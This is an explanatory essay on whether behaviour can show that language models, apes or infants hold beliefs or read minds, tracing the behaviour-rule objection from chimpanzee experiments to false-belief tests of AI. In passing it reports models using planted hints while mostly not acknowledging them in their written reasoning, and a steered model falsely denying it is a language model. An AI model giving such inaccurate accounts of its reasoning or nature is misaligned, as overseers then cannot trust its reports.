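# Can behaviour show that a language model believes or knows anything? The behaviour-rule objection, from animals to AI

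## Having beliefs, ascribing beliefs, and the evidence of behaviour

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, in most cases, train further to answer as an assistant. Users routinely say that a model knows a fact or believes something false. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such statements are ever literally true, and much of their disagreement is about the evidence, which is mostly behaviour. Researchers on animal minds have faced the same problem. They have argued for decades over the behaviour-rule objection, which holds that a result is no evidence for a mental state if a simple link between cue and response would also produce it.

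Suppose a user types "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a model continues with "Austin". The user then types in a story about David and Marta, who buy wine for a party. David stores the wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill it. David comes home and wants to serve the wine. Asked where David thinks it is, the model answers that he thinks it is in the garage. Anthropic gave the first prompt to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to the news report *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*. The story belongs to a set that Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran on 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*.

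The answer "Austin" raises the question whether the model itself believes or knows that Austin is the capital of Texas. The answer "garage" raises the question whether the model represents what David believes, a capacity psychologists call mindreading, or theory of mind. A dog may lack this capacity and still believe that there is food under the sofa. "Garage" is correct about David's belief but wrong about where the wine is, so it doesn't express the model's own view of the wine's location. The user would have to ask a separate question to learn that view. Since the wine is fictional, even the reply "fridge" would show at most that the model takes the wine to be in the fridge in the story.

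Belief here means taking something to be the case, and knowledge means being right about something in a way that is better than a lucky guess. What more either requires is disputed. To ascribe a mental state to a system is to say that the system has it. These definitions are deliberately minimal, because a definition can decide in advance what counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) gives the example of empathy: some scientists treat emotional contagion in an animal as enough to show empathy, an inference that holds on some philosophical accounts of empathy but not on others. Likewise, a definition of belief that requires a living body rules out belief in language models before anyone runs a test.

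### The false-belief task

The story about the wine is a false-belief task, a test of whether a subject expects someone to act on a mistaken belief instead of on the facts. Three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, proposed the method in 1978 in commentaries on David Premack and Guy Woodruff's study of whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. When a character's belief is true, a subject can predict what the character will do from the facts alone, without considering the character's mind. That prediction differs from one based on the character's belief only when the belief is false.

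Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test for children in 1983. A boy, Maxi, puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a green one. None of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard as the place where Maxi would look. Among children aged four to six, 57% did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

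Nearly every version of the procedure has the same steps. A character puts an object in one place, the start location, and leaves. A second character moves it to another place, the end location. The first character returns, and the subject has to say where that character thinks the object is or will look for it. The right answer is the start location. The true-belief control condition differs only in that the first character is present and sees the move, so the right answer is the end location.

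A good score on false-belief stories means little without true-belief stories as a control. A subject with a fixed habit of naming the start location would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong. Some models come close to this. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested several sizes of OLMo 2, an open model. At the end of its first training stage, the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got 93.8% of false-belief stories right when the final sentence used the word "thinks", but only 18.8% of the matching true-belief stories. When the final sentence had the character going to get the object, it got 54.2% of the false-belief stories and 89.6% of the true-belief stories right.

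Kouwenhoven and colleagues hold that it is fair to credit a model with theory of mind only if its success does not depend on whether a character's belief is true or false. This standard is strict, since adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the gap is far smaller in people than in models.

The stories that both groups used also guard against other habits. There are 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, 192 passages in all. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence is about thinking or acting, and which location is mentioned first and which last. Every passage mentions both locations twice, which is why David takes a drink from the fridge. People got about 82.7% right. The best of the 41 models got 74.5% and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two locations. Trott and colleagues left out the leading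 commercial models because their makers disclose too little about how they train them, so 74.5% is not an upper limit on what language models can do.

### How a language model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) outlines two stages of training. In pretraining, a developer runs the network over text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, the developer trains it on chosen examples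 of prompts with responses, and then on human rankings of responses, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.

The weights don't change during an ordinary conversation, but the text in the context window does. The context window holds the text the model can take into account, which consists of any instructions from the developer, the user's messages and the replies so far. The network uses this text to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A program then samples a token (draws one according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the network again. Producing the phrase "in the garage" takes a few such rounds.

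Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers on different occasions, and a single reply is only one sample. Experimenters with access to the probabilities can skip the draw. Trott and colleagues gave each model the story up to the words "David thinks the wine is in the" and computed log P(garage) − log P(fridge), counting a positive result as the answer "garage". If a model gave "garage" a probability of 0.6 and "fridge" 0.2, the difference would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The method works even for base models that cannot answer questions, but it forces a choice between the two words. A model that gave them probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, and nearly all the rest to other words, would get the same score.

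Some sceptics argue that the model has no beliefs because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that it ignores posttraining, which optimises the network for more than predicting the next token, and that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its models develop their own strategies during training and that it does not understand how they do most of what they do. When its researchers traced the Dallas prompt through the network, they found that the model first arrived at Texas and from there at Austin. Nobody could have inferred these steps from the training objective. However, they do not establish that the model has a belief, since it may only be performing a two-step lookup.

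### Model, instance and character

"The model believes that Austin is the capital" is ambiguous because several things could be the believer. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish them. The trained model is the architecture together with its weights, an abstract function that is the same in every conversation. A physical instance is a piece of hardware that runs the model for some period. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. The persona is the character that the text presents as its speaker.

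The hardware is a poor candidate for the thing that has beliefs, because a provider may send successive messages of one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor may handle many conversations at once. The trained model doesn't fit well either, because the same weights behave very differently in different contexts, so no single set of beliefs fits all of that behaviour. Many philosophers therefore lean towards the virtual instance or something close to it. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether it has a mind in the full sense.

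Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, rejects all these candidates. He thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is not enough for a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the prediction at token 101 can draw on 64,000 such links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). Their reply shows that far more than a transcript carries over. It is harder to say whether what carries over is enough like memory or conviction to make a single subject, since counting links cannot settle that.

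The distinction applies to the exchange about Austin and the wine. The link between Texas and Austin is stored in the weights, so it is present in every conversation. The wine's move to the fridge is only in one conversation's context window. If these are beliefs at all, the trained model could hold the one about Austin, but only an instance could hold the one about the wine. From here on, "instance" means a virtual instance.

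The characters a model plays complicate this further. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes one trained model introducing itself under two prompts. Under the first, it said it was Gemma, a large language model from Google DeepMind. Under a role-play prompt, it said it was Lyra Silversong, archivist of the Grand Repository of Eldoria. Nobody would conclude that the model believes in Eldoria, but the helpful assistant is a character too. On a view that Beckmann and Butlin describe, posttraining shapes an assistant persona, and by default the model works by predicting what that persona would do. On this view, "Austin" is what the assistant would say, and the same model playing a confused tourist might well answer "Dallas". Some philosophers, whom Keeling and Street (2026) call illusionists, deny that characters have any mental states and regard them as projections in the user's mind.

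### What a model says about itself

Animals cannot tell researchers what they believe. Language models can produce statements about their beliefs, but asking a model whether it believes something does not settle the question, because developers train models on human writing, which is full of people reporting what they think, doubt and feel. A model can produce "I firmly believe that Austin is the capital" because people write sentences like that, whether or not the network contains anything that the word "believe" describes.

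Role-play makes it harder to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes Llama 3.3 70B's responses to questions about itself. Asked in one role whether it was a large language model, it replied that it was, but that it was "also an engineer". After the researchers altered its internal activity to push it away from its default persona, it replied that it was not a large language model at all. The same weights produced both replies, at least one of which is false.

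Models' accounts of their own reasoning have a similar weakness. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. People also give confident but mistaken reasons for their choices, so this doesn't count especially against machines. But a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model has some access to itself that an observer lacks. Self-reports may therefore carry some information, though a bare "I believe" from an assistant carries very little.

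### Kinds of behavioural evidence

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, the information its internal activity carries, and whether the model uses that information. Behavioural tests work on any system, including commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and researchers can compare the scores with human ones. But keeping track of a belief, recalling a memorised answer and following a superficial cue can all produce the same reply.

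Correct answers are the simplest behavioural evidence and, alone, the weakest. False-belief stories and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model's training data may have included them, a problem known as contamination. Failure is also ambiguous, since a child may fail because she does not understand the question, and a base model because it cannot reply in the required form. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance from competence. On their account, how a system performs on a task is evidence of the underlying ability, but further facts can overturn that evidence.

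Consistency across wordings is a stricter test. Someone who believes that Austin is the capital of Texas should answer "Austin" when asked what the capital is, and should also deny that it is Houston. In the false-belief experiments, changes of wording have had very uneven effects. When Trott and colleagues gave the stories to 21 assistant-trained models as questions instead of unfinished sentences, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%. Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get", however, changed OLMo 2's scores dramatically.

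Choices are another kind of evidence, because a belief should guide what a subject does as well as what it says. In one experiment GPT-4, now an old model, played a repeated game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. People usually settle into taking turns. GPT-4 could predict that pattern when asked, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option in every round.

A belief should also respond to new evidence. If we add a line to the story in which Marta phones David to say that the wine is in the fridge, the answer should change from garage to fridge. If she phones to ask about the snacks instead, the answer should stay the same. If the answer changes in both cases or in neither, it does not depend on what David has learned.

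Transfer to new situations is the hardest of these to test well, because deciding what counts as new takes care. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and found none of their stories there. But the stories still follow a familiar pattern, in which someone moves an object without another person seeing, and a model could have learned that pattern without seeing these particular stories. A model that keeps track of beliefs should also be able to handle a forged signature or a bluff at cards, where nobody leaves the room and no object is moved.

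## The behaviour-rule objection in research on apes and infants

In 1978, Premack and Woodruff concluded that the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed one language-trained chimpanzee pictures of people struggling with problems, such as a shuttered door, and let her choose among other pictures, some of which suggested a solution, such as a key. She did reasonably well. However, as *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* points out, she might simply have associated doors with keys. That association would be a behaviour rule, because it links something she can observe to a response without taking into account what the person in the picture wants.

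Woodruff and Premack went on to look for deception. A chimpanzee watched food go into one of two containers, both out of reach. A trainer then searched whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate. A trainer dressed in green gave the chimpanzee any food he found, while one dressed in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to indicate the full container to the trainer in green and the empty one to the trainer in white. They may have meant to mislead the trainer in white, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, notes that they could also have learned which gesture led to a reward with each colour of clothing.

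In 1990, the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities. One person, the Knower, was in the room while food went into one of four cups, and a second, the Guesser, came in afterwards. Each then pointed to a cup, and two chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower. They could have been following whoever had been in the room, so the researchers next kept both people in the room and put a bag over the Guesser's head. The chimpanzees preferred the Knower over 30 trials, but they chose at random in the first five. An animal that understood why the Knower was worth following should have done well from the start, so these chimpanzees had probably learned a second cue, the bag. According to *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, ten years after his original paper Premack credited apes with understanding what others perceive and want, but no longer what they believe.

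### The food-competition experiments

Chimpanzees also did badly when they had to beg for food. They begged from either of two people, even though one had a bucket over her head. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, attributed this failure to the task. Wild chimpanzees hardly ever get help finding food that one animal can keep for itself, but they compete for such food all the time.

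In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues therefore made a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food. The two waited on opposite sides of a middle room with two pieces of food in it. Dominants took almost everything they could see and reach. In some trials, one piece lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. Subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one both animals could see. The subordinates got a short head start, so they had to choose before they could watch where the dominant went.

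The 2001 experiments moved from what the dominant chimpanzee can see now to what it has seen before. They used twelve chimpanzees, nine of them as subordinates, in 33 pairs with 16 trials each. Two cloth barriers stood in the middle cage, and an experimenter hid a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one barrier. The subordinate always watched the hiding and could see whether the dominant's door was open or shut. In two of the four conditions, the experimenter hid the food once, with the dominant's door either shut or partly open. In the other two, the dominant watched the experimenter hide the food behind one barrier, and the experimenter then moved it behind the other with the dominant's door either shut or still open. In all four conditions, the subordinate saw the same things when it chose: two barriers, a piece of food and a closed door across the cage.

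Subordinates got more of the food when the dominant had not seen the hiding or the move. In each comparison, eight of the nine subordinates showed this difference and the ninth showed none. Their success did not change over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn the right choices during the experiment. In some trials where the dominant had watched, the subordinate stayed in its own cage for the full 30 seconds before the dominant's release and stared at the closed door.

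In a second experiment, a dominant watched the food being hidden, and during a 90-second pause the experimenters sometimes replaced that dominant with another that had seen nothing. Seven of eight subordinates got more food when competing against the newcomer, and the eighth showed no difference.

In a third experiment, subordinates had to choose between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen in its present place, and they showed no preference. Hare and colleagues point out that many dominants had started to follow the subordinate to whichever barrier it approached, which they did in 34% of trials. When a dominant does this, it makes little difference which piece the subordinate picks.

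The main measure, how much food the subordinate gets, has a weakness because it depends partly on the dominant. A dominant that knows where the food is may reach it faster and discourage its rival. Heyes raises this possibility and adds that Povinelli's group had trouble replicating results of this type. Hare and colleagues found that informed and uninformed dominants approached about equally often, but the informed ones could still have arrived sooner. The subordinates' own approaches are better evidence, but those results were weaker. Subordinates held back significantly more from a dominant that had seen a single hiding, but the difference was not significant when the food had moved. According to *Vicarious representation*, later work with adequate controls replicated the original finding that subordinates prefer food the dominant cannot see.

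### Two explanations of the same choices

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that such results cannot show mindreading, however often they are replicated. A subordinate would choose as the chimpanzees did whether it represented what the dominant knows or followed a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant animal has faced".

| During the hiding | Mindreading explanation | Behaviour rule | Both predict |
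|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant's door is shut | It did not see the food, so it does not know where it is | It did not face the food | The subordinate goes for the food |
| The dominant's door is open | It saw the food, so it knows where it is | It faced the food | The subordinate holds back |
| The door is open for the hiding and shut for the move | It does not know the new place | It did not face the food in its present place | The subordinate goes for the food |
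| The door is open for both | It knows the new place | It faced the food in its present place | The subordinate holds back |
| One dominant watches and another takes over | The newcomer does not know | The newcomer did not face the food | The subordinate goes for the food |

The shortest form of the rule gives the wrong prediction in two of these cases. When the food moves behind the dominant's shut door, the dominant has already faced it in the old place, so the rule needs the words "in its present place". When a newcomer takes over, a different dominant has faced the food, so the rule needs the words "this dominant". Someone who thinks chimpanzees read minds could complain that the sceptic is adding clauses after seeing the results.

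Povinelli and Vonk reply that a chimpanzee forms general categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", rather than relying on separate reflexes, and uses them to predict what others will do next. A mindreading chimpanzee needs these categories too. To work out that the newcomer doesn't know where the food is, it must first register that this animal was not there, facing the food, when the food was put in its present place. Both explanations therefore include the extra clauses, and the mindreading explanation adds a further step about what the newcomer knows.

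We can set out the objection as follows.

1. No animal can observe another's mental state directly. A mindreader has to infer it from cues it can observe, such as where the other animal was and which way it faced.
2. The mindreader then uses the inferred state to choose a response, so its responses depend on those cues.
3. An animal that linked the same cues straight to the same responses would behave in the same way without representing any mental state.
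4. Chimpanzees could have such a link for the cues in the food-competition experiments, because they have met these cues before or because evolution prepared them to use them.
5. If a behaviour rule that an animal could have would produce a result, the result is no evidence that the animal reads minds.
6. The food-competition results are therefore no evidence that chimpanzees read minds.

Povinelli and the philosopher Robert Lurz call this a logical problem because it doesn't arise from a flaw in any particular experiment. Let C be the cues, M the mental state and R the response. A mindreader infers M from C, and M then leads to R. If we remove M and link C directly to R, the behaviour stays the same. A better control experiment changes C, but the sceptic can then write a rule for the new C. Povinelli and Vonk wrote, "Control will chase control with no end in sight." In 2007 Derek Penn and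 Povinelli pressed the objection against research on animal mindreading as a whole.

Defenders of mindreading had often argued that one idea about what others know is simpler than a long list of links between particular cues and responses. Povinelli and Vonk reply that a mindreading chimpanzee would need concepts of mental states as well as the behavioural categories, whereas the chimpanzee they describe needs only the categories. They also suggest why people find mindreading in apes so plausible. Human ancestors may already have been good at predicting behaviour when they evolved a second system that explains the same behaviour in terms of minds. If so, humans and chimpanzees would do many of the same things, and humans would automatically see mindreading in both.

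The two camps also disagree about whether a natural setting makes the experiments more convincing. Hare and colleagues trust their experiments more because chimpanzees competing for food would need to understand one another. Povinelli and Vonk trust them less because chimpanzees are most likely to have evolved special rules for such situations. Both expectations are reasonable, since a natural task gives the best chance of success to a mindreader and also to an animal with the right rule.

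Premise 5 is the easiest to challenge, because a result can favour one hypothesis over another even when it is consistent with both. Povinelli and Vonk instead proposed getting around premise 4 with an experiment for which the animal could not already have a rule.

### Infants, and a different kind of simpler explanation

Children under four usually fail the standard false-belief task, but in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants pass a nonverbal version. The infants watched a woman put a toy in a green box and later reach towards that box twice. In one condition, the toy then moved to a yellow box, apparently by itself, while she was away. When she came back, infants looked longer if she reached for the yellow box, where the toy was, than if she reached for the green one. Psychologists often treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants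 seemed to expect her to act on a false belief. When she had been present for the move, infants looked longer if she reached for the green box.

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman replied in the same year that the infants could be using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This is Povinelli's objection applied to infants. Like the chimpanzee's rule, this one cannot include the idea of seeing as a mental state, so "saw" must mean something observable, such as facing the toy with nothing in the way.

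In *False belief in infancy* (2014), Heyes proposed an explanation that needs no rule about people. On her account, infants look longer at whatever combination of colours, shapes and movements is newer to them. They had seen an arm move towards the green box three times and never towards the yellow one, so a reach for yellow was new. When the woman was present for the move, the infants had just watched the toy travel towards yellow, which made the reach for yellow less new. When she was away, they watched the same movement, but then she suddenly reappeared. A striking event can disrupt memory of what came just before it, an effect that researchers have found in pigeons, monkeys, human adults and infants. The infants may therefore have forgotten the toy's movement.

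In Povinelli's account, a chimpanzee understands behaviour well enough to sort actions into general categories and predict what others will do. In Heyes's account, an infant need not understand anything about agents during the test, because ordinary attention and memory can explain its responses. Heyes's account applies only if the infants were distracted or the displays differed in novelty, so researchers can test it by tracking where infants look, or by replacing the person with an inanimate object and checking whether the effect remains. Heyes regards the problem as difficult but solvable. Eye-tracking cannot provide evidence against Povinelli's rule in the same way, because an animal that follows the rule has to watch the same events as a mindreader.

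### False beliefs in apes

Apes had failed false-belief tests for years. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) mention a nonverbal test that five-year-old children passed easily and chimpanzees failed. In the same year, Call and Tomasello answered Premack and Woodruff's question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes their answer that chimpanzees definitely have one in a broad sense, but might not in the narrow sense of understanding false beliefs.

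*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) then reported a test that required no choice from the apes. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched videos while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. In one video, a person in a King Kong suit hid in one of two haystacks while a human actor watched. King Kong then left while the actor was away. When the actor came back and walked towards a point between the haystacks, the researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first. A second video used a stolen stone and two boxes.

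With the haystacks, 30 of 40 apes looked at one or the other, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where the actor wrongly believed King Kong to be. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten (p = 0.098), which misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the boxes, 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either one looked first at the place that matched the actor's false belief (p = 0.016). Across the 29 apes that took part in both tests, the preference was clear (p = 0.001).

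The design excluded several simple habits, such as looking at the first or last place where the object had been. Heyes proposed in 2017 that general processes could also explain where the apes looked, but a control experiment with inanimate objects provided evidence against her proposal. Perner and Ruffman's rule is harder to exclude. Krupenye and colleagues concede that in principle it can explain the results of any false-belief task in which an object changes place. But they think it fits poorly with the range of other evidence about apes, especially tests in which a subject has to draw on its own experience.

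### Learning from one's own experience

Heyes had proposed such a test in 1998, building on earlier ideas, and it became known as the goggles test. Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with buckets. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one, and finds that she can see through the blue one when it is over her head but not through the red one. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one person in each, and she can beg from either. If she begs from the person under the blue bucket, she must have used her own experience to work out which person can see her.

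Povinelli and Vonk require that the cue be arbitrary, such as the colour of a bucket, and that the subject has never watched anyone else behave in connection with it. A subject that has never met people under red buckets cannot have learned or inherited the rule "people under red buckets do not respond to begging". The earlier test with buckets did not meet these conditions, because the chimpanzees had already had many chances to see how people behave when something covers their faces.

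The first positive results came from human infants. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks gave 18-month-olds either an opaque blindfold to wear or one that looked the same but let them see through it. The infants then sat opposite a blindfolded adult who turned towards an object. Those who had worn the opaque blindfold followed the adult's gaze less. In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined the blindfolds with a false-belief test. After watching someone hide an object, an actor put on a blindfold, and the object then disappeared. Only infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked in anticipation at the place where the object had been.

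Apes did less well. Vonk and Povinelli found that chimpanzees failed a begging test with see-through and opaque visors. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, first adapted Meltzoff and Brooks's method for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The chimpanzees spent eight minutes with a mask that was either opaque or see-through at close range. An experimenter then held a mask that looked the same to her face and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at the correct toy in about 60% of trials and at the wrong one in about 33%, whichever mask they had experienced.

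In a second test, chimpanzees competed with an experimenter for food, and 18 of them reached the test phase. Each could steal food from one of two boxes in front of the experimenter, who pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee's hand. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fine black screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen while the lids stood open. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. The chimpanzees chose the opaque lid about 56% of the time, or 13 to 14 times in 24 trials, compared with the 12 expected from guessing. The difference from chance was statistically significant (p = 0.036), and it disappeared when the experimenter left the room.

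Karg and colleagues take this as strong evidence because sceptics had designed the test. But the effect is small, and the chimpanzees did no better when the second lid was plainly transparent, which should have been an easier problem. They also got food for choosing the opaque lid and lost it for choosing the screen, so they could have learned the right choice from the coloured frame that marked one of the lids. The researchers found no improvement over the trials, but gradual learning would be hard to detect with an advantage of one or two choices in 24.

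In 2019 Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined self-experience with the false-belief video in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They randomly assigned 47 apes to experience a cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance. Every ape then watched the same film, in which the King Kong character hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor watched. After the actor hurried behind the barrier, King Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor came out and reached between the boxes for six seconds.

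An ape that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the actor to search in the first box, since he could not have seen the move. An ape that knew it as see-through should expect nothing in particular, since the actor would have seen the object leave. To measure this, the researchers computed a score for each ape:

(time looking at the first box − time looking at the second box) ÷ (time looking at either)

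An ape that looked at the first box for 1.5 seconds and at the second for 0.5 seconds would score 0.5, and an ape with no preference would score 0. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box and got no score. Of the other 30, the 13 with opaque experience favoured the first box (p = 0.019), and the 17 with see-through experience showed no reliable preference (p = 0.42). The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033).

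The apes' first looks did not differ between the groups (p = 0.46), although first looks had been the main measure in 2016. Kano and colleagues argue that total looking time is more reliable because it covers a longer period, and several studies of humans have found the same. Still, the positive result comes from 30 animals and one of two measures. It would be stronger if another lab had repeated it with looking time as the only measure, chosen in advance.

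The result does count against the plain form of Perner and Ruffman's rule. Both groups of apes watched the same actor do the same things, so a rule that linked his behaviour to his next move would have led both groups to the same expectation.

### The line-of-sight reply

Sceptics can add the ape's experience to the rule. According to Lurz, an animal could think of seeing as a physical relation, an unobstructed straight line between someone's eyes and an object. Through contact with the barrier, the ape would learn whether such lines pass through it. During the film it would apply a new version of the old rule, that agents search for an object in the last place where they had a clear line to it. The ape would then have learned about cloth and lines, but it need not have any idea that the actor has experiences or beliefs.

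The psychologist Gergely Csibra had made a related point in 1998. He argued that seeing is a mental concept only for someone who understands that it leaves the seer with a representation of what they saw. An animal could predict others well from just the physical relation between the seer and the thing seen. This argument also applies to Povinelli and Vonk's bucket test, although they thought that an animal's passing it would make them highly confident of mindreading.

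This reply gives up what made the original rule attractive, which was that an animal could learn it by watching others. The new rule requires the animal to notice how a barrier affects its own view, remember this when the barrier looks different from a distance, and apply it to somebody else. Meltzoff and Brooks describe this as learning a psychological fact about the barrier, how it affects oneself, and extending it to others. In Karg and colleagues' second test, the chimpanzee also had to ignore its current view, in which the screen looked opaque. It is then unclear how following the rule differs from having a simple understanding of what others can see.

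An experiment could still tell the explanations apart by using a mirror, which lets a person see a chimpanzee without looking straight at it. Lurz and colleagues tested chimpanzees with mirrors in 2018, and Kano and colleagues cite the result as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill take an intermediate position. They propose that humans have, from infancy, a fast and inflexible system for tracking what others have encountered and where they last encountered it. Someone with only this system could predict where a person will search for a moved object, and so could pass every test described so far. But the system could not track false beliefs about identity, such as the belief that the two sides of one object are two different objects. Kano and colleagues accept that apes may have no more than this system, and they suggest testing false beliefs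 about identity next.

### Replications and other species

The infant results have not replicated reliably. By 2018 several groups had tried to repeat the looking test on which Senju's and the ape experiments were based. In one version, the actor sees the object move to a second box but stops watching before it disappears, so participants should look at the second box. In the other, she misses the move as well, so they should look at the first box. With both infants and adults, the replications mostly succeeded when the actor saw the move and failed when she missed it. Two groups found that when she missed it, participants looked at the wrong box more than chance would predict.

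People may simply have looked at the last place the object had been. That habit gives the right answer when the actor sees the move and the wrong one when she doesn't. Senju and colleagues used the version where it gives the right answer, but the habit cannot easily explain their result, since both groups of infants watched the same video and only one group looked at the predicted place. The two ape studies are less open to this objection. Kano and colleagues chose the version in which the actor misses the move because it had been harder to replicate in humans, and their apes with opaque experience still looked at the correct box. Baillargeon and others blame the failures to replicate in humans on differences in procedure, such as films that did not hold the participants' attention.

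Results from other animals vary. Two studies found that monkeys failed looking tests of false belief, although they passed the versions in which the actor's belief was true. Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer what others can see, as the title of one paper states. Scrub jays and ravens do draw on what they themselves have seen or stolen when they protect hidden food from thieves, according to two studies that Kano and colleagues cite. These differences matter for the objection because, even if a sceptic could word a rule to explain success in any species, the rule alone would not explain why ravens succeed and dogs fail.

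### What the sceptics accept

These sceptics can all accept that animals have minds and beliefs. Povinelli and Vonk reject the view that chimpanzees only learn chains of stimulus and response, and write that everyone in the debate agrees that the chimpanzee's mind contains representations. They ask whether any of those represent mental states, or whether all of them represent behaviour and other observable things. Heyes uses belief in her own explanation of the infant experiments. She argues that the experiments work by changing what the infants themselves believe about the toys and boxes, and that researchers have mistaken this for a change in what the infants think the woman believes.

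The rule in the food-competition experiments also depends on what the subordinate takes to be the case. To avoid food that a dominant has faced in its present place, the subordinate has to remember where the food is now, although it saw it somewhere else a few seconds earlier, and which animal was there when it was moved. If the subordinate is wrong about where the food is, it will go to the wrong barrier. On the minimal definition of belief, as taking something to be the case, a sceptic who explains the behaviour by this rule therefore already credits the chimpanzee with beliefs about food and about other chimpanzees. A sceptic who wanted to deny those beliefs too would need a different argument and would have to address different evidence, for example on whether chimpanzees revise their choices when they learn that earlier information was unreliable.

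## When a possible simpler explanation weakens the evidence

The behaviour-rule objection depends on its fifth premise, that a result is no evidence for mindreading if the animal could have a behaviour rule that would also produce it. In everyday reasoning this standard is too strict. A wet street is some evidence of rain, even though a street-cleaning truck would also leave the street wet. If we know that a truck comes past every morning, though, the wet street is much weaker evidence. How much another possible explanation weakens the evidence depends on what reason we have to believe it and how strongly it predicts what we saw.

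### Severe tests

The philosopher Marta Halina, in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that sceptics about animal mindreading assume that data support every hypothesis they fit. She illustrates the mistake with a set of scales. A runner steps on the scales before and after a marathon, and both readings are 50 kilograms. The readings fit the hypothesis that the runner lost no more than five kilograms and the hypothesis that the runner lost no more than half a kilogram. But these scales register only changes of one kilogram or more, so they would have shown a loss of six kilograms but not a loss of 700 grams. The readings are therefore good evidence for the first hypothesis but not for the second.

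The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would probably fail it if it were false. Halina thinks the mindreading experiments meet this standard. Each tests a specific prediction, for example that chimpanzees stealing food from a competitor will reach through an opaque tunnel more often than a transparent one. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, a well-run experiment has at most a 5% chance of a positive result if the tunnel's opacity makes no difference. The general hypothesis that chimpanzees understand what others can see yields many such predictions, including that they will gesture to a person's front and not to her back. Halina finds it unlikely that so many of these predictions would succeed if the general hypothesis were false.

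Halina argues that sceptics have taken no such risk with the behaviour-rule hypothesis. If chimpanzees pass a test, sceptics describe a rule linking the cue in that test to the response, and if chimpanzees fail, sceptics count the failure in their own favour. She compares this to Mayo's example of a Texan who shoots at a board and then draws a target around the holes, which gives him several bull's-eyes however badly he shoots.

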